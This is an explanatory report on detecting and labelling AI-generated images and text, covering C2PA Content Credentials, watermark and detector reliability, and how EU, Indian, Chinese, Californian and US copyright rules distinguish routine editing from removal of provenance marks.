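Repeated watermark tests on the same photograph can give different results. In January 2026 the White House posted an arrest photograph altered to make the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appear to be crying. The Intercept (2026) first found Google's watermark in it, but further tests at Google's request gave inconsistent results. Her lawyer, who had witnessed the arrest, said she had been calm, which was evidence about the scene that did not depend on the watermark.

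AI images can also go unnoticed without any processing to hide them. In March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traces such pictures from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, through the French agency Abaca Press to newsrooms including *Der Spiegel* and Baig and Kietzmann's own, Deutsche Welle. Each buyer had trusted its supplier, and many agencies later blocked SalamPix or told clients to stop using its pictures. Baig and Kietzmann found nonsense lettering on a wall and a car in one image. Similar lettering appeared in the McConnell case, but there it came from the tool users had chosen to examine a real photograph.

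### Writers accused of using AI

Publishers and clients face the same problem with text, but authors seldom have anything like the blurry original on Telegram. The horror novel *Shy Girl*, by Mia Ballard, was due for release in the US in 2026 when *The New York Times* presented its publisher, Hachette, with evidence of AI use. A test by Max Spero, chief executive of Pangram, had classed 78% of the text as AI-generated. Hachette pulled the book. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reports that Ballard denies using AI herself and blames an editor for the passages in question.

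The score does not settle that dispute, because heavy AI editing can also produce a high score, as it did for the reworded abstracts of Karr and colleagues. Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026) quotes an industry blogger who accused Hachette of cancelling Ballard without giving her a chance to defend herself publicly.

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, lost a smaller job. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (31 October 2026), she says that she wrote a sample herself and that a prospective client then told her several detectors had flagged it. McGraw believes the result cost her the work. The client confirmed the screening but told NPR that she had chosen another writer for experience and fit. Public evidence cannot settle whether McGraw wrote the sample or why the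 client chose someone else, because each claim rests only on the word of the person making it.

Spero told NPR that Pangram can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. He was speaking about the detector in general, and NPR does not name the tools that flagged McGraw. NPR also cites a June 2026 study in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate of four detectors. Pangram recognised AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 AI texts that a person had rewritten. These figures measure how often Pangram misses AI text, whereas McGraw's complaint is about a false positive.

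The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, said in May 2026 that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". It also warned that undetected AI work erodes readers' trust. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He thinks editors may reject a suspicious submission but should not accuse its author.

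McGraw now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping the inconsistency will look human. She is trying to get past detectors, as someone disguising an LLM's essay would, although she says her writing is not AI-generated.

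## Records that carry a file's editing history

Sally McGraw could not show her client how she had written the disputed sample, because a finished text does not contain its drafts. C2PA designed Content Credentials to record this kind of history. Each program that creates or edits a file can attach a signed record of what it did, and the next program can add its own.

### How software builds a record

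The standard has reached version 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes each signed account in that version as a manifest with three parts. Assertions are single statements about the file, such as the camera model or a list of edits. A claim gathers the assertions, and a digital signature protects the claim.

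When someone takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software does the following:

1. It writes the assertions, including a list of actions. The first action is "created", with a code for the kind of source, in this case a digital camera.
2. It runs the bytes of the picture through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing one bit of the picture gives a completely different code. This is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to one exact file.
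3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the manifest in the picture file, in a region that the hash leaves out.

A checking program later recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one, and the check fails if they differ. Light compression and a pasted face both change the file's bytes, so both produce the same "mismatch" error.

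An editing program that supports C2PA starts its own manifest with the action "opened" and a link to the source file, which the standard calls an ingredient. It copies the camera's manifest into the new file, lists its own edits, computes a new hash and signs the new manifest. C2PA has other types of link for a picture placed inside a larger one and for a prompt or image given to an AI model.

The older manifests in such a chain are harder to check than the newest one. A program can verify that the camera signed its manifest, but it can't recompute the camera's hash, because the edited file no longer contains the original picture. C2PA (2026) states in version 2.3 of its specification that the hard bindings of earlier files "cannot be validated for ingredients". The viewer therefore has to trust that the editing program started from the photograph the camera signed and made the edits it listed.

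An untouched file can also fail a check because it is old. A C2PA manifest stops being valid when its signing certificate expires unless it has a time-stamp from an independent authority, which C2PA encourages software to add.

### Changes of encoding and changes of meaning

The specification distinguishes editorial from non-editorial changes. An editorial transformation "alters either the intent or meaning or both of the digital content". Re-encoding a video for a slower connection is non-editorial. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the specification for version 2.2, defines the individual actions, and only some definitions specify which side of the line an action falls on:

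| Action | Definition | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoded | "A conversion of one encoding to another", including changes of resolution, bitrate and format | Non-editorial |
| Repackaged | "A conversion of one packaging or container format to another" | Non-editorial |
| Enhanced | "Applied enhancements such as noise reduction, multi-band compression, or sharpening" | Non-editorial |
| Resized | "Changes to either content dimensions, its file size or both" | None given |
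| Cropped | "Areas of the asset's digital content were cropped out" | None given |
| Translated | "Changes to the language of the content" | None given |
| Edited | "Generalized actions that would be considered editorial transformations of the content" | Editorial |
| Unknown | "Something happened, but the claim_generator cannot specify what" | None given |

The "claim generator" in the last row is the software that writes the manifest. It also assigns the action names, and no checking program measures whether an edit changed the content's meaning. For example, shrinking a picture fits both "resized", which has no classification, and "transcoded", which counts as non-editorial.

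"Enhanced" is the most awkward category now that AI tools do much of the sharpening. One of C2PA's worked examples for version 2.4 records a generative AI modification as "enhanced", with a separate code showing that a trained model did it. Someone who ran the picture of the blaze near Erbil airport through an AI sharpener could have received a similar record, and it would have been accurate even though the fire in the new version was much bigger. A viewer would see from the code that a model had been used, but the word "enhanced" would suggest that nothing important had changed.

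Leaving crops unclassified seems right, since a crop can tidy a composition or remove a person whose presence explains the scene. It also means the standard cannot settle the most important disputes. C2PA did this on purpose, as its guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

The list of actions may be incomplete. In version 2.2, software can set a field to declare that it has listed every action. If the field is missing or set to "false", a reader may assume that there were unlisted actions. Google's (2026) code for version 2.4 treats a manifest as conformant only if the software sets this field to either "true" or "false". In version 2.2, the order of the actions after the first has no meaning, so a viewer cannot tell from the list whether an AI edit came before or after a crop.

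For text, the record can contain information that a detector could not infer. A "translated" action can name the source and target languages. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it could publish the English version with a link to her signed original. This would settle whether the English was translated from her own paper, which no analysis of the English words can do. However, the binding between the record and the text breaks easily. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification stores a plain text's manifest in invisible characters, and copying only part of the text makes the manifest invalid. Replacing non-breaking spaces with regular ones, which changed a detector's verdicts on Czech essays, would also make it invalid because the hash would no longer match.

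### One photograph on its way to a reader

In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a photojournalist takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, and the newspaper's picture desk crops it and darkens the corners in an editor that also supports it. Suppose that none of the systems after the picture desk do. The content delivery network in the fourth row is a group of servers that keeps copies of a website's files close to its readers and often shrinks pictures to fit their screens.

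| Step | What happens to the file | The record | What a viewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The camera takes and signs the picture | Begins | A device with this certificate signed exactly these bytes |
| Picture desk | An editor crops the picture and darkens the corners | Grows by one manifest | The editing program vouches for the source and the listed edits |
| Newsroom system | The system writes a caption into the file's ordinary metadata | Breaks | Something changed after the crop |
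| Content delivery network | The network makes smaller, recompressed copies | Disappears, or stays attached but broken | The file differs from the signed one, or nothing at all |
| Social platform | A reader uploads a copy, and the platform recompresses it and drops the metadata | Disappears | Nothing about origin or editing |

Adding a caption in a newsroom can invalidate a photo's C2PA record without changing a pixel. C2PA advises software to include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible, to protect details such as the date and location, so a caption added later by another program counts as a change to the file.

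At the fourth step, an honest picture can look more suspicious than one whose manifest has been removed. If the delivery network discards the manifest, a checking program finds no Content Credentials. If the network copies the manifest into the smaller picture, the program finds a signed hash that doesn't match the picture, as it would after tampering. The network's metadata settings, which the photographer never sees, determine which result the reader gets.

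Every step in the table could have extended the record instead. The newsroom system could have added its caption through a new manifest, and the network and the platform could each have recorded "transcoded" with a link to the previous version. A reader could then follow a chain of five manifests from the small, recompressed copy back to the camera.

Some publishers remove the editing history themselves. C2PA's implementation guidance, citing a 2019 survey of news sites, notes that many publishers, including *The New York Times*, strip metadata from images. The guidance advises against deleting or replacing a record but accepts exceptions. A site may move a large record to an external location to save space, and a publisher may want to replace a record to remove all details of capture and editing and leave only its own details. Someone passing off another person's video as their own would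 replace its record in the same way. Both replacement records are valid, and neither includes the reason for the change.

### Missing records

According to the deployment guidance, a check may find nothing because the file came from a tool that does not conform to the standard, or because something stripped the record during handling. It warns that taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file can be enough to strip the record. It advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously".

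Treating a file without Content Credentials cautiously is reasonable if that means looking for other evidence, but not if it means suspecting the sender. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, which began in June 2025. This figure understates adoption because other products write Content Credentials without having passed, but most cameras and programs in use are older than the scheme. A missing record, like a missing watermark, is weak evidence of laundering when most honest files lack one too. If 98% of honest files and all laundered files reach a website without a record, a missing record raises the odds of laundering by only about 2%.

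A missing record is more informative when someone knows the file should have one. If a photographer's camera signs every picture and she sends files straight from the memory card, an unsigned file from her has probably gone through some other program. An editor could reasonably ask her which one, and it might be the email app on her phone.

### Finding a record again

C2PA addresses stripped records with soft bindings, which identify a picture by its appearance or by a mark hidden in it instead of by its exact bytes. When a publisher releases a picture, it can store a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A program can later use the soft binding to find that copy.

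With a watermark, the publisher hides an identifier in the picture. The program reads it and looks up the matching manifest. Since someone could copy a watermark into an unrelated picture, the manifest may also contain a fingerprint of the original, which the program compares with the picture. The tests of ordinary editing showed that how often the watermark can still be read depends on the processing.

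A fingerprint is computed from the picture itself, so it needs no hidden mark. Suppose a program divides a picture into 64 patches and writes 1 for each patch brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the rest. Compression might flip two of the 64 bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. A repository that accepts up to five differences would find the compressed copy. It would also find a forged copy with one small face replaced, since that would change only a few patches. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review fingerprint matches.

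The recovered manifest describes the file that the publisher signed, so its hard binding will still fail on the copy on the reader's screen. But the reader now has a trustworthy version to compare with that copy. AFP's fact-checkers had to search for such a version by hand when they traced the sharpened picture of the US pilot to a blurry copy on Telegram.

The same lookup helps detect a replaced manifest. C2PA describes a citizen journalist who signs a video of civil unrest and stores its manifest in a repository. Years later, someone else replaces the manifest and presents the video as recent. A news producer who searches the repository finds the original manifest, with its earlier time-stamp. This works only because the journalist chose to store a copy. Storing a copy can also reduce the creator's privacy, because a repository can return the record to anyone who has the picture, including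 details that the creator later removed from the file. C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or delete entries and decide which manifests the public can search.

### What a valid signature covers

The checking tool described in the deployment guidance reports an intact record as "valid" or "trusted". Both mean that nobody has altered the record or the file since signing. "Trusted" also means that the signer is on a list that C2PA maintains.

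C2PA signatures use X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. A signature can show who signed a record but not whether its contents are accurate, just as a browser's padlock shows that a visitor has reached the bank's website but not whether the bank's advertisements are accurate.

A signer doesn't vouch for everything in the record. The specification separates "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which the software received from elsewhere. Anything a person typed in counts as gathered. If a photographer enters "Tehran, 1 March", the signature protects those words from later changes, but the camera company does not confirm them. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide to open-source software for adding these records, the software by default treats the hard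 binding as created and everything else as gathered. Unless developers change that setting, the signer vouches for the file's bytes but not for the list of edits.

Accurate records can also mislead. A camera that photographs a poster of an AI image correctly records a digital capture. If a designer adjusts an AI image that arrived without a record, her editing program correctly lists "opened" and "edited", with the code for human edits, and links to a source file that has no manifest. A full check shows that the source's provenance is unknown, but a website that displays only the latest entry would show only human edits. C2PA lets the program label the source as AI-made if it has that information, which it would if it had called the generator itself, but not if the designer had downloaded the picture.

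### Redaction

A photograph's record can endanger the person who took it or someone in it, for example by giving the location of a witness's home. C2PA therefore allows a later signer to remove assertions from the manifests of earlier versions. The new claim must list a reference to each removed assertion that includes its type, so anyone can see that, say, the metadata or a thumbnail is gone, but not what it contained.

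Software must not redact the list of actions, which a viewer needs to understand the file's history, or the hard binding, which a viewer needs to check the file's integrity. However, it may redact a link to a source file. If nothing else refers to that source's manifest, the software must then delete the whole manifest, including its list of actions. The viewer can still see that a link was there.

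Version 2.2 of the C2PA standard defines four reasons for redaction: personal information, invalid data, trade secrets and government confidentiality. Google's code for version 2.4 requires a reason with every redaction. These reasons are the closest the standard comes to recording purpose, but each is still only the editor's claim. Someone could cite "personal information" when removing a thumbnail that shows a different scene. Software can attach a reason to any action, but C2PA has defined standard reasons only for redaction, so there is none for "cropped to fit the page".

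Redaction and stripping can remove the same location data from a picture, but only redaction leaves a signed notice that something is missing. A photographer who wants to protect a source therefore has good reason to prefer redaction, provided that every program that later handles the file keeps the record.

### Proving that an edit was on a list

In a chain of manifests, the viewer has to trust each editing program. Cryptographers have developed an alternative based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Let P be the original photograph, s the camera's signature on it, pk the camera's public key and P′ the published picture. The editor proves that there exist a P and an s such that

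Verify(pk, P, s) = valid and P′ = f(P), where f is on the permitted list.

The checker receives the edited photo P′, the camera's key and the proof, but not the original photo P. If a newspaper crops a bystander out of a picture, readers can confirm that the rest came unchanged from a signed photograph without learning anything about the bystander or having to trust the newspaper's software.

*PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) was the first general system of this kind. Each proof covers the whole history, so the next editor can make another permitted change and update the proof. The prototype handled pictures of 128 × 128 pixels and took about five minutes to produce a proof.

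*VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) made the method work for 30-megapixel photographs, which have about 1,800 times as many pixels. When the signer is a device with little computing power, such as a camera, a proof takes just over 13 minutes and costs about $0.54 in rented computing. With a more powerful signer, it takes just over three minutes and costs $0.13. Checking the proof takes less than a second either way. *Eva* (2024) extended the idea to compressed video, and needed about 2.4 hours on consumer hardware for a two-minute high-definition clip.

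At 2024 prices, a newspaper that publishes 100 photographs a day could produce the slower kind of proof for all of them for $54 a day. For a platform that recompresses a million uploads a day, each day's proofs would cost $540,000 and take about 25 years of computing time on one machine. Prices have probably fallen since then, but the platforms that strip records would also have to produce the most proofs.

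In PhotoProof, an administrator lists the permitted changes when setting up the system. A news agency might allow crops and brightness changes, while a court might allow only lossless conversion. A proof guarantees that the editor used only listed operations, but a listed crop can still remove a person whose presence explains the scene. Semi-fragile watermarks also depend on a designer's list, but they sometimes accept an unlisted change by accident, which a proof can't do. A picture without a proof is as ambiguous as one without an editing record, since its editor may have used an ordinary program.

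### "Derived from" and "author of"

In March 2026, Gu and colleagues recommended that systems record "derived from" separately from "author of", ideally in signed logs of each transformation. This would help when a real photograph picks up an AI tool's mark, since viewers may mistake the last tool used for the picture's author.

If a photographer uses an AI tool to erase a lamp post, a record with only one field for origin has to name either her camera or the tool. A record with two fields can name the camera as the origin of the photograph and the tool as the origin of the edited version. Content Credentials already have most of the necessary parts: the "opened" action, the link to the source file and an option to mark which regions of a picture an AI changed. The proposal's main contribution is to apply the same separation to watermarks, which can outlast the record.

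Gu and colleagues offer this as advice for running such systems and have not specified or tested a format. They expect signed logs to be most reliable when people edit inside a managed set of programs. Most of a picture's route from the picture desk to the social platform is outside such a set.

Even a perfect log has no information about a file's history before the first entry. If somebody brightened an AI image that arrived without a record, or a scanned family photograph from 1995, the log would show either one as a version derived from a file of unknown origin.

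## How laws separate ordinary editing from removal of marks

Content Credentials rarely record the reason for an edit, but lawmakers must still decide which edits require a mark and which removals to forbid. They can consider the operation itself, its effect on the content's meaning, or what the editor knew and intended. Most laws combine these tests, so the same edit can be allowed under one law and a breach of another.

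Suppose a newspaper films an interview in Portuguese with a factory manager, using a camera that signs its recordings. An AI tool translates her answers, and the newspaper makes two English versions, one with subtitles and one in which an AI copy of her voice speaks English. The voice tool adds a watermark and signed metadata to the second version. The newspaper's website then compresses both clips, which removes the camera's signature and the voice tool's metadata and may destroy the watermark.

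### Standard editing in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, are exempt. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

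The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain the exception. Standard editing prepares existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond it when it materially changes the content's "meaning, style or intent", where "intent" refers to the content's message and not the editor's motive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception covers. These are some of their examples:

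| Content | No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, AI translation | AI summaries, rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Pictures | Minor cropping, sharpening for clarity, colourising a black-and-white picture, blurring faces | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning, altering someone's body shape or skin colour |
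| Sound and video | Compression, noise removal, minor changes of playback speed | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice, realistic video of events that did not occur |

The list names operations, but most entries depend on whether the operation changes the content's meaning. Noise removal is exempt only if it leaves the substance unchanged, and removing an object requires a mark only if it changes what the picture shows. A photographer who erases a lamp post would probably be exempt.

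In the example, neither the subtitles nor the compression needs a mark. The dubbed version does, because it contains realistic speech in a specific person's voice. The newspaper probably has its own duty to disclose the dub, because Article 50(4) requires professional users of AI to disclose deep fakes visibly. The European Commission treats AI-processed audio as harmless when the speaker's words and way of speaking stay the same, but the dub changes both. The test for a deep fake is whether the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to its audience, so the newspaper's honest motive doesn't matter. If viewers can tell they are hearing a dub, the clip might fall outside the definition.

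A system that makes both minor and major edits only has to mark the major ones. Its provider therefore has to decide which kind each output is, and a request to "polish" a text can produce either, as it did in the experiments on abstracts and peer reviews.

The main objection is that software can't judge meaning from the file alone. The exemption for sharpening "for enhanced clarity" would cover the picture of the US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man, but not the picture from Erbil in which AI editing had enlarged the fire, even if the user had asked for the same sharpening. Telling these apart requires the original and some knowledge of why the size of the fire matters. A colourised photograph poses a similar problem if the colour of a flag or uniform identifies a side in a war.

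A provider arguably does not have to draw the line exactly, because the exception removes the duty to mark but does not forbid marking. A cautious company can therefore mark everything its tool processes. This is easy for the company, but it burdens photographers whose real pictures then carry an AI mark.

People can apply the test more easily than software can. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) turns the Commission's examples into rules for classifying social media posts, and those rules ignore additions such as a news logo at the start of a video. A person reading a post can see its caption and surroundings, which the editing tool could not. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) also says the exception depends on meaning. It gives the easy case of an AI fact-checker that writes its own justification for a verdict, which counts as new content.

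### Translation between May and July

The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, listed AI translations, summaries and colourised pictures as changes that require a mark, as the law firm Covington noted at the time. The final text, which followed within eleven weeks, exempts translations of text, colourising and the blurring of faces, but still requires a mark on summaries.

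For example, the change affects a researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it into English. The draft would have required the translation tool to mark the English version, but the final text allows the tool to leave it unmarked.

The exemption also opens a gap. If a chatbot writes a watermarked article in German and someone translates it into English with a separate tool, the watermark disappears, and the translation tool has no duty to add a new one. Possibly nobody has broken Article 50(2), even though an AI wrote every sentence of the unmarked English article. The person who had it translated may have wanted to hide its origin or only to read it in English.

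Translation can also change meaning, as when the manager says that the factory "may" close and the subtitles say that it "will". The guidelines attach no condition to their example of AI translation, but the general definition of standard editing still applies, so a translation that distorts its source arguably falls outside the exception. A provider could hardly check every translated sentence for distortion.

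A published translation may need a visible label even when the tool does not have to mark it. Article 50(4) requires disclosure for text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission gives a reviewed, AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example that meets these conditions, which suggests that a newspaper should label a translated article that nobody checked.

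The guidelines treat the subtitled and dubbed versions of the interview differently, although both contain the same English words. That is defensible, because dubbing replaces the manager's own voice, which a Portuguese speaker could use to check the translation in the subtitled version.

### What the EU's Code of Practice expects marks to survive

In June 2026 the Commission published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers can sign it to help show that they comply with Article 50, though signing is not conclusive proof. Google has signed, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). Three of the Code's measures deal with lost marks.

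Under Measure 3.3, signatories should make their marks and detection tools robust, as far as technically feasible, to "typical processing operations". These include compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, back-translation, printing and scanning a picture, and filming a screen. Signatories assess malicious behaviour separately, and the examples given are "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks".

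The two lists do not match what honest and dishonest people do. Regeneration is on the malicious list, but popular AI editors regenerate whole pictures for people who only want better lighting. The typical list includes replacing letters with look-alike characters, which few honest authors have any reason to do. The lists can still be defended, because Measure 3.3 uses them to sort tests for engineers to run, not to accuse anyone. Whether a mark survives compression does not depend on the sender's intent.

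The qualification "technically feasible" matters a lot for text, because a provider whose watermark favours certain words cannot make it survive translation, and the law does not require a technique that doesn't exist. *Watermarking* (2026) treats performance after such changes as part of legal compliance and proposes a certificate, a detector report and continued monitoring. Providers that follow the Code will have measured how often ordinary processing destroys their marks, and publishing the results would help investigators as well as regulators.

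Measure 1.2 comes closest to a test of purpose, but its main duty covers only metadata. Signatories should keep the metadata marks in files their AI systems receive, as far as feasible, and not intentionally remove or alter them. The measure exempts "good faith, legitimate processing" where changing or replacing the metadata is necessary to keep the information accurate and functional, as well as processing for purposes such as security audits and research. Signatories must also forbid their users to remove metadata marks intentionally, with the same exceptions, although providers of open-source systems only have to recommend this in their documentation. Signatories may not sell or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings".

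The word "necessary" matters in the example. The voice tool receives a video with the camera's signed record, and after dubbing, that record no longer matches the file. Writing a new record that links to the camera's would be necessary, because the old one would otherwise fail every check, but deleting the old record without a trace would be hard to call necessary.

This test is harder to apply when someone removes metadata to protect a person. If the video's metadata gives the location of the manager's home, the newspaper has a good reason to remove it, but the removal is still intentional. The measure does not list source protection among its examples, though the words "such as" could allow it. A rule against all intentional removal would treat the newspaper the same as someone hiding a fake.

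Measure 2.2 covers content that has lost its marks. Signatories may add forensic detection, which works without a mark, but the Code considers such detectors not "mature enough" to meet the quality requirements of Article 50(2). It also lets companies restrict the results to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. Both positions are consistent with the false positive rates on real photographs, and both are reasons for caution about using a detector's score to accuse someone of removing a mark.

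Each of these rules can apply to compressing the dubbed clip. The guidelines treat compression as standard editing, so it does not require another mark. Under Measure 3.3, the voice tool's provider should have made sure that the existing marks survive compression. If the newspaper compresses the clip with a signatory's AI tool, Measure 1.2 lets that tool replace the metadata where necessary. A user who compresses the clip to remove the metadata breaks the terms of use. If every mark is gone, only the optional detector in Measure 2.2 is left.

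Most of these rules do not apply to online platforms, where most compression happens. The European Commission does not count a platform as a user or provider of AI under the Act if it only distributes other people's content. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks but cannot fine them under Article 50 for dropping the marks.

### India's condition on meaning

India's amended IT rules, in force since 20 February 2026, attach duties to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual content that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real and people are likely to take it for a real person or event. The definition does not cover AI-written text. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) lists exclusions for editing, preparing documents and improving accessibility.

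The editing exclusion covers "routine or good faith editing" such as formatting, colour adjustment, transcription and compression, provided the edit does not materially alter the content's substance, context or meaning. This condition decides most cases, although "good faith" sounds like a test of purpose. If an editor cuts a sentence from the interview for length and accidentally reverses what the manager meant, the exclusion does not cover the edit, even though the editor acted in good faith. Because the rule covers "routine *or* good faith" editing, a routine edit seems to qualify without any inquiry into motive.

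Gupta reports in *Good-faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* that government guidance exempts reducing a file's size for faster uploads, transcribing interviews and stabilising shaky video. ThePrint also lists translating "a speech or video into another language without manipulating content".

The subtitled and compressed clip is therefore clearly outside India's definition, and the dubbed one may be too. The EU requires a mark on the dub because of the cloned voice, while the Indian guidance seems to exempt it as long as the translation is faithful. On a stricter reading, though, the dub could fall within India's definition. According to Mondaq's *India's New Frontier in Digital Content and AI Regulation*, the exclusion is for tools used "solely" to improve such things as accessibility or translation, and it does not apply if the process generates "any material part"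 of the content. An AI voice that speaks the whole interview arguably generates a material part.

India's meaning test has the same weakness against laundering as the EU's. People who hide the origin of an AI image normally want it to show the same thing afterwards, so their processing passes any test of meaning. But the exclusion does not remove the duty to label the image, because an image that was synthetic before compression is still synthetic afterwards.

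India requires companies that handle the content not to let anyone remove or modify its labels or metadata. Companies that fail to do this can lose their legal protection from liability for what users post. As Freshfields describes it, this duty applies regardless of purpose. A platform whose software drops metadata from synthetic videos while compressing them could therefore be in breach, even though compression itself is listed as a harmless edit.

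Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers. When no mark remains, platforms probably have to run a detector, a technology that the EU's Code describes as immature. The detector could wrongly flag a phone picture as synthetic even if the photographer truthfully declared it real.

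### China's ban on malicious removal

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, explicitly tie the ban on removing labels to purpose. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Article 10 forbids any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal these labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so. An earlier Chinese regulation, which took effect in January 2023, banned the use of technical means to remove labels without mentioning malice.

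The Measures do not define "maliciously". In its ordinary sense, the word would exclude the newspaper whose website drops metadata to save bandwidth, and include someone who strips the dub's label to pass it off as the manager speaking English. A prosecutor could not prove malice from the file and would need messages, payments or a pattern of similar conduct. Defenders of the word can answer that courts have long inferred purpose from such evidence in criminal and civil cases, and that the older wording, read literally, made anyone who cropped off a label an offender.

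The Measures also anticipate that labels will disappear. A platform must check the metadata of uploaded content and then label it according to the evidence:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

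If compression drops the metadata from the dubbed clip and the newspaper declares its AI use when it uploads the clip, viewers see a notice that the clip may be AI-generated instead of one that it is. They are less certain, but the newspaper is not accused of anything. The third row is riskier for honest people, because "other traces" can come from a phone's processing or a neural codec, and readers who don't know the scheme may take "suspected" as an accusation.

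A missing visible label does not always mean that someone removed it, either. An AI provider may supply content without a visible label at a user's request if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep records of the recipient for at least six months. Those records can show that the content never had a visible label, which nobody could tell from the content alone.

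### California's duties on platforms

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must build a hidden disclosure into the content their systems create. The disclosure names the provider and the system, and must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed these duties to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 1 January 2027.

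The platform duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it reliably shows that an AI system or a camera produced the content, and let users inspect the data. They also must not "knowingly strip" such data or its digital signatures.

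"Knowingly" concerns the company's state of mind but requires less than malice. A platform that strips records to save storage, with no wish to deceive anyone, could still be in breach. It might argue that its compression software works automatically and that nobody knew about a particular file, but this defence looks weak given the duty to look for provenance data. If a platform has just found the camera's record in an uploaded interview, it can hardly claim ignorance when it publishes a copy without that record.

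The Act bans platforms from stripping system provenance data, such as the type of device or AI system, but not data that could identify a person. This partly meets an objection that civil-liberties advocates might raise, that platforms should be free to remove data that endangers users. The Act's duty falls on platforms, so someone who removes a mark from the dubbed clip before uploading it does not breach the duty, and the platform then has nothing to preserve. The duty is useful mainly because it could make ordinary losses rarer. If most platforms kept their records, a missing record would be better evidence of deliberate removal.

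### Knowledge and intent in US copyright law

Since 1998, US law has taken into account why someone removes hidden data. Section 1202 of the Copyright Act protects "copyright management information", such as a work's title, author and terms of use. A photographer's name in a file's metadata can qualify.

Someone who removes this information breaks section 1202(b) only if they did so intentionally, without authority from the copyright owner or the law, and knew that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. In civil cases, having reasonable grounds to know is enough. The section also covers people who distribute works knowing that someone else removed the information, with the same requirement about infringement. Courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation.

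*Stevens v. CoreLogic*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2018, concerned metadata lost through ordinary processing. Photographers sued a company whose software removed embedded metadata when it resized pictures for property listings. They lost because they could not show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that this would lead to infringement. The court required evidence such as a past pattern of conduct, not just the general possibility that someone might copy an unlabelled photograph.

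*Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020) had the opposite outcome. A BuzzFeed journalist published a photographer's picture without permission and replaced his credit with the name of a law firm. Another appeals court upheld an award against BuzzFeed, reasoning that a false credit could conceal the company's own infringement. The photographer's name was missing from the published picture in both cases, but the cases differed in what the people responsible knew, which the courts established from testimony and the circumstances of publication.

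The strict second condition protects companies that process files in bulk. Without it, a website that resized 1,000 photographs and lost their metadata could owe at least $2.5 million. But it also means a company can strip credits from a very large number of pictures for years without liability, at photographers' expense. California's "knowingly strip" rule does more to preserve the data, since it applies whenever a platform knows it is removing the data, even if it foresees no harm.

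Section 1202 is poorly suited to preventing AI laundering. A person who removes the mark from a wholly AI-generated image usually conceals no infringement, because US copyright does not protect material that an AI generated without human authorship. A mark that records only "made with AI" may not even count as copyright information. Lawmakers could keep the section's structure but change the harm it requires, making it an offence to remove a mark while knowing that this will conceal AI origin from people who would rely on that information. The newspaper that removes the manager's address would not break this rule if it disclosed the dub in some other way.

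### One compression, six rules

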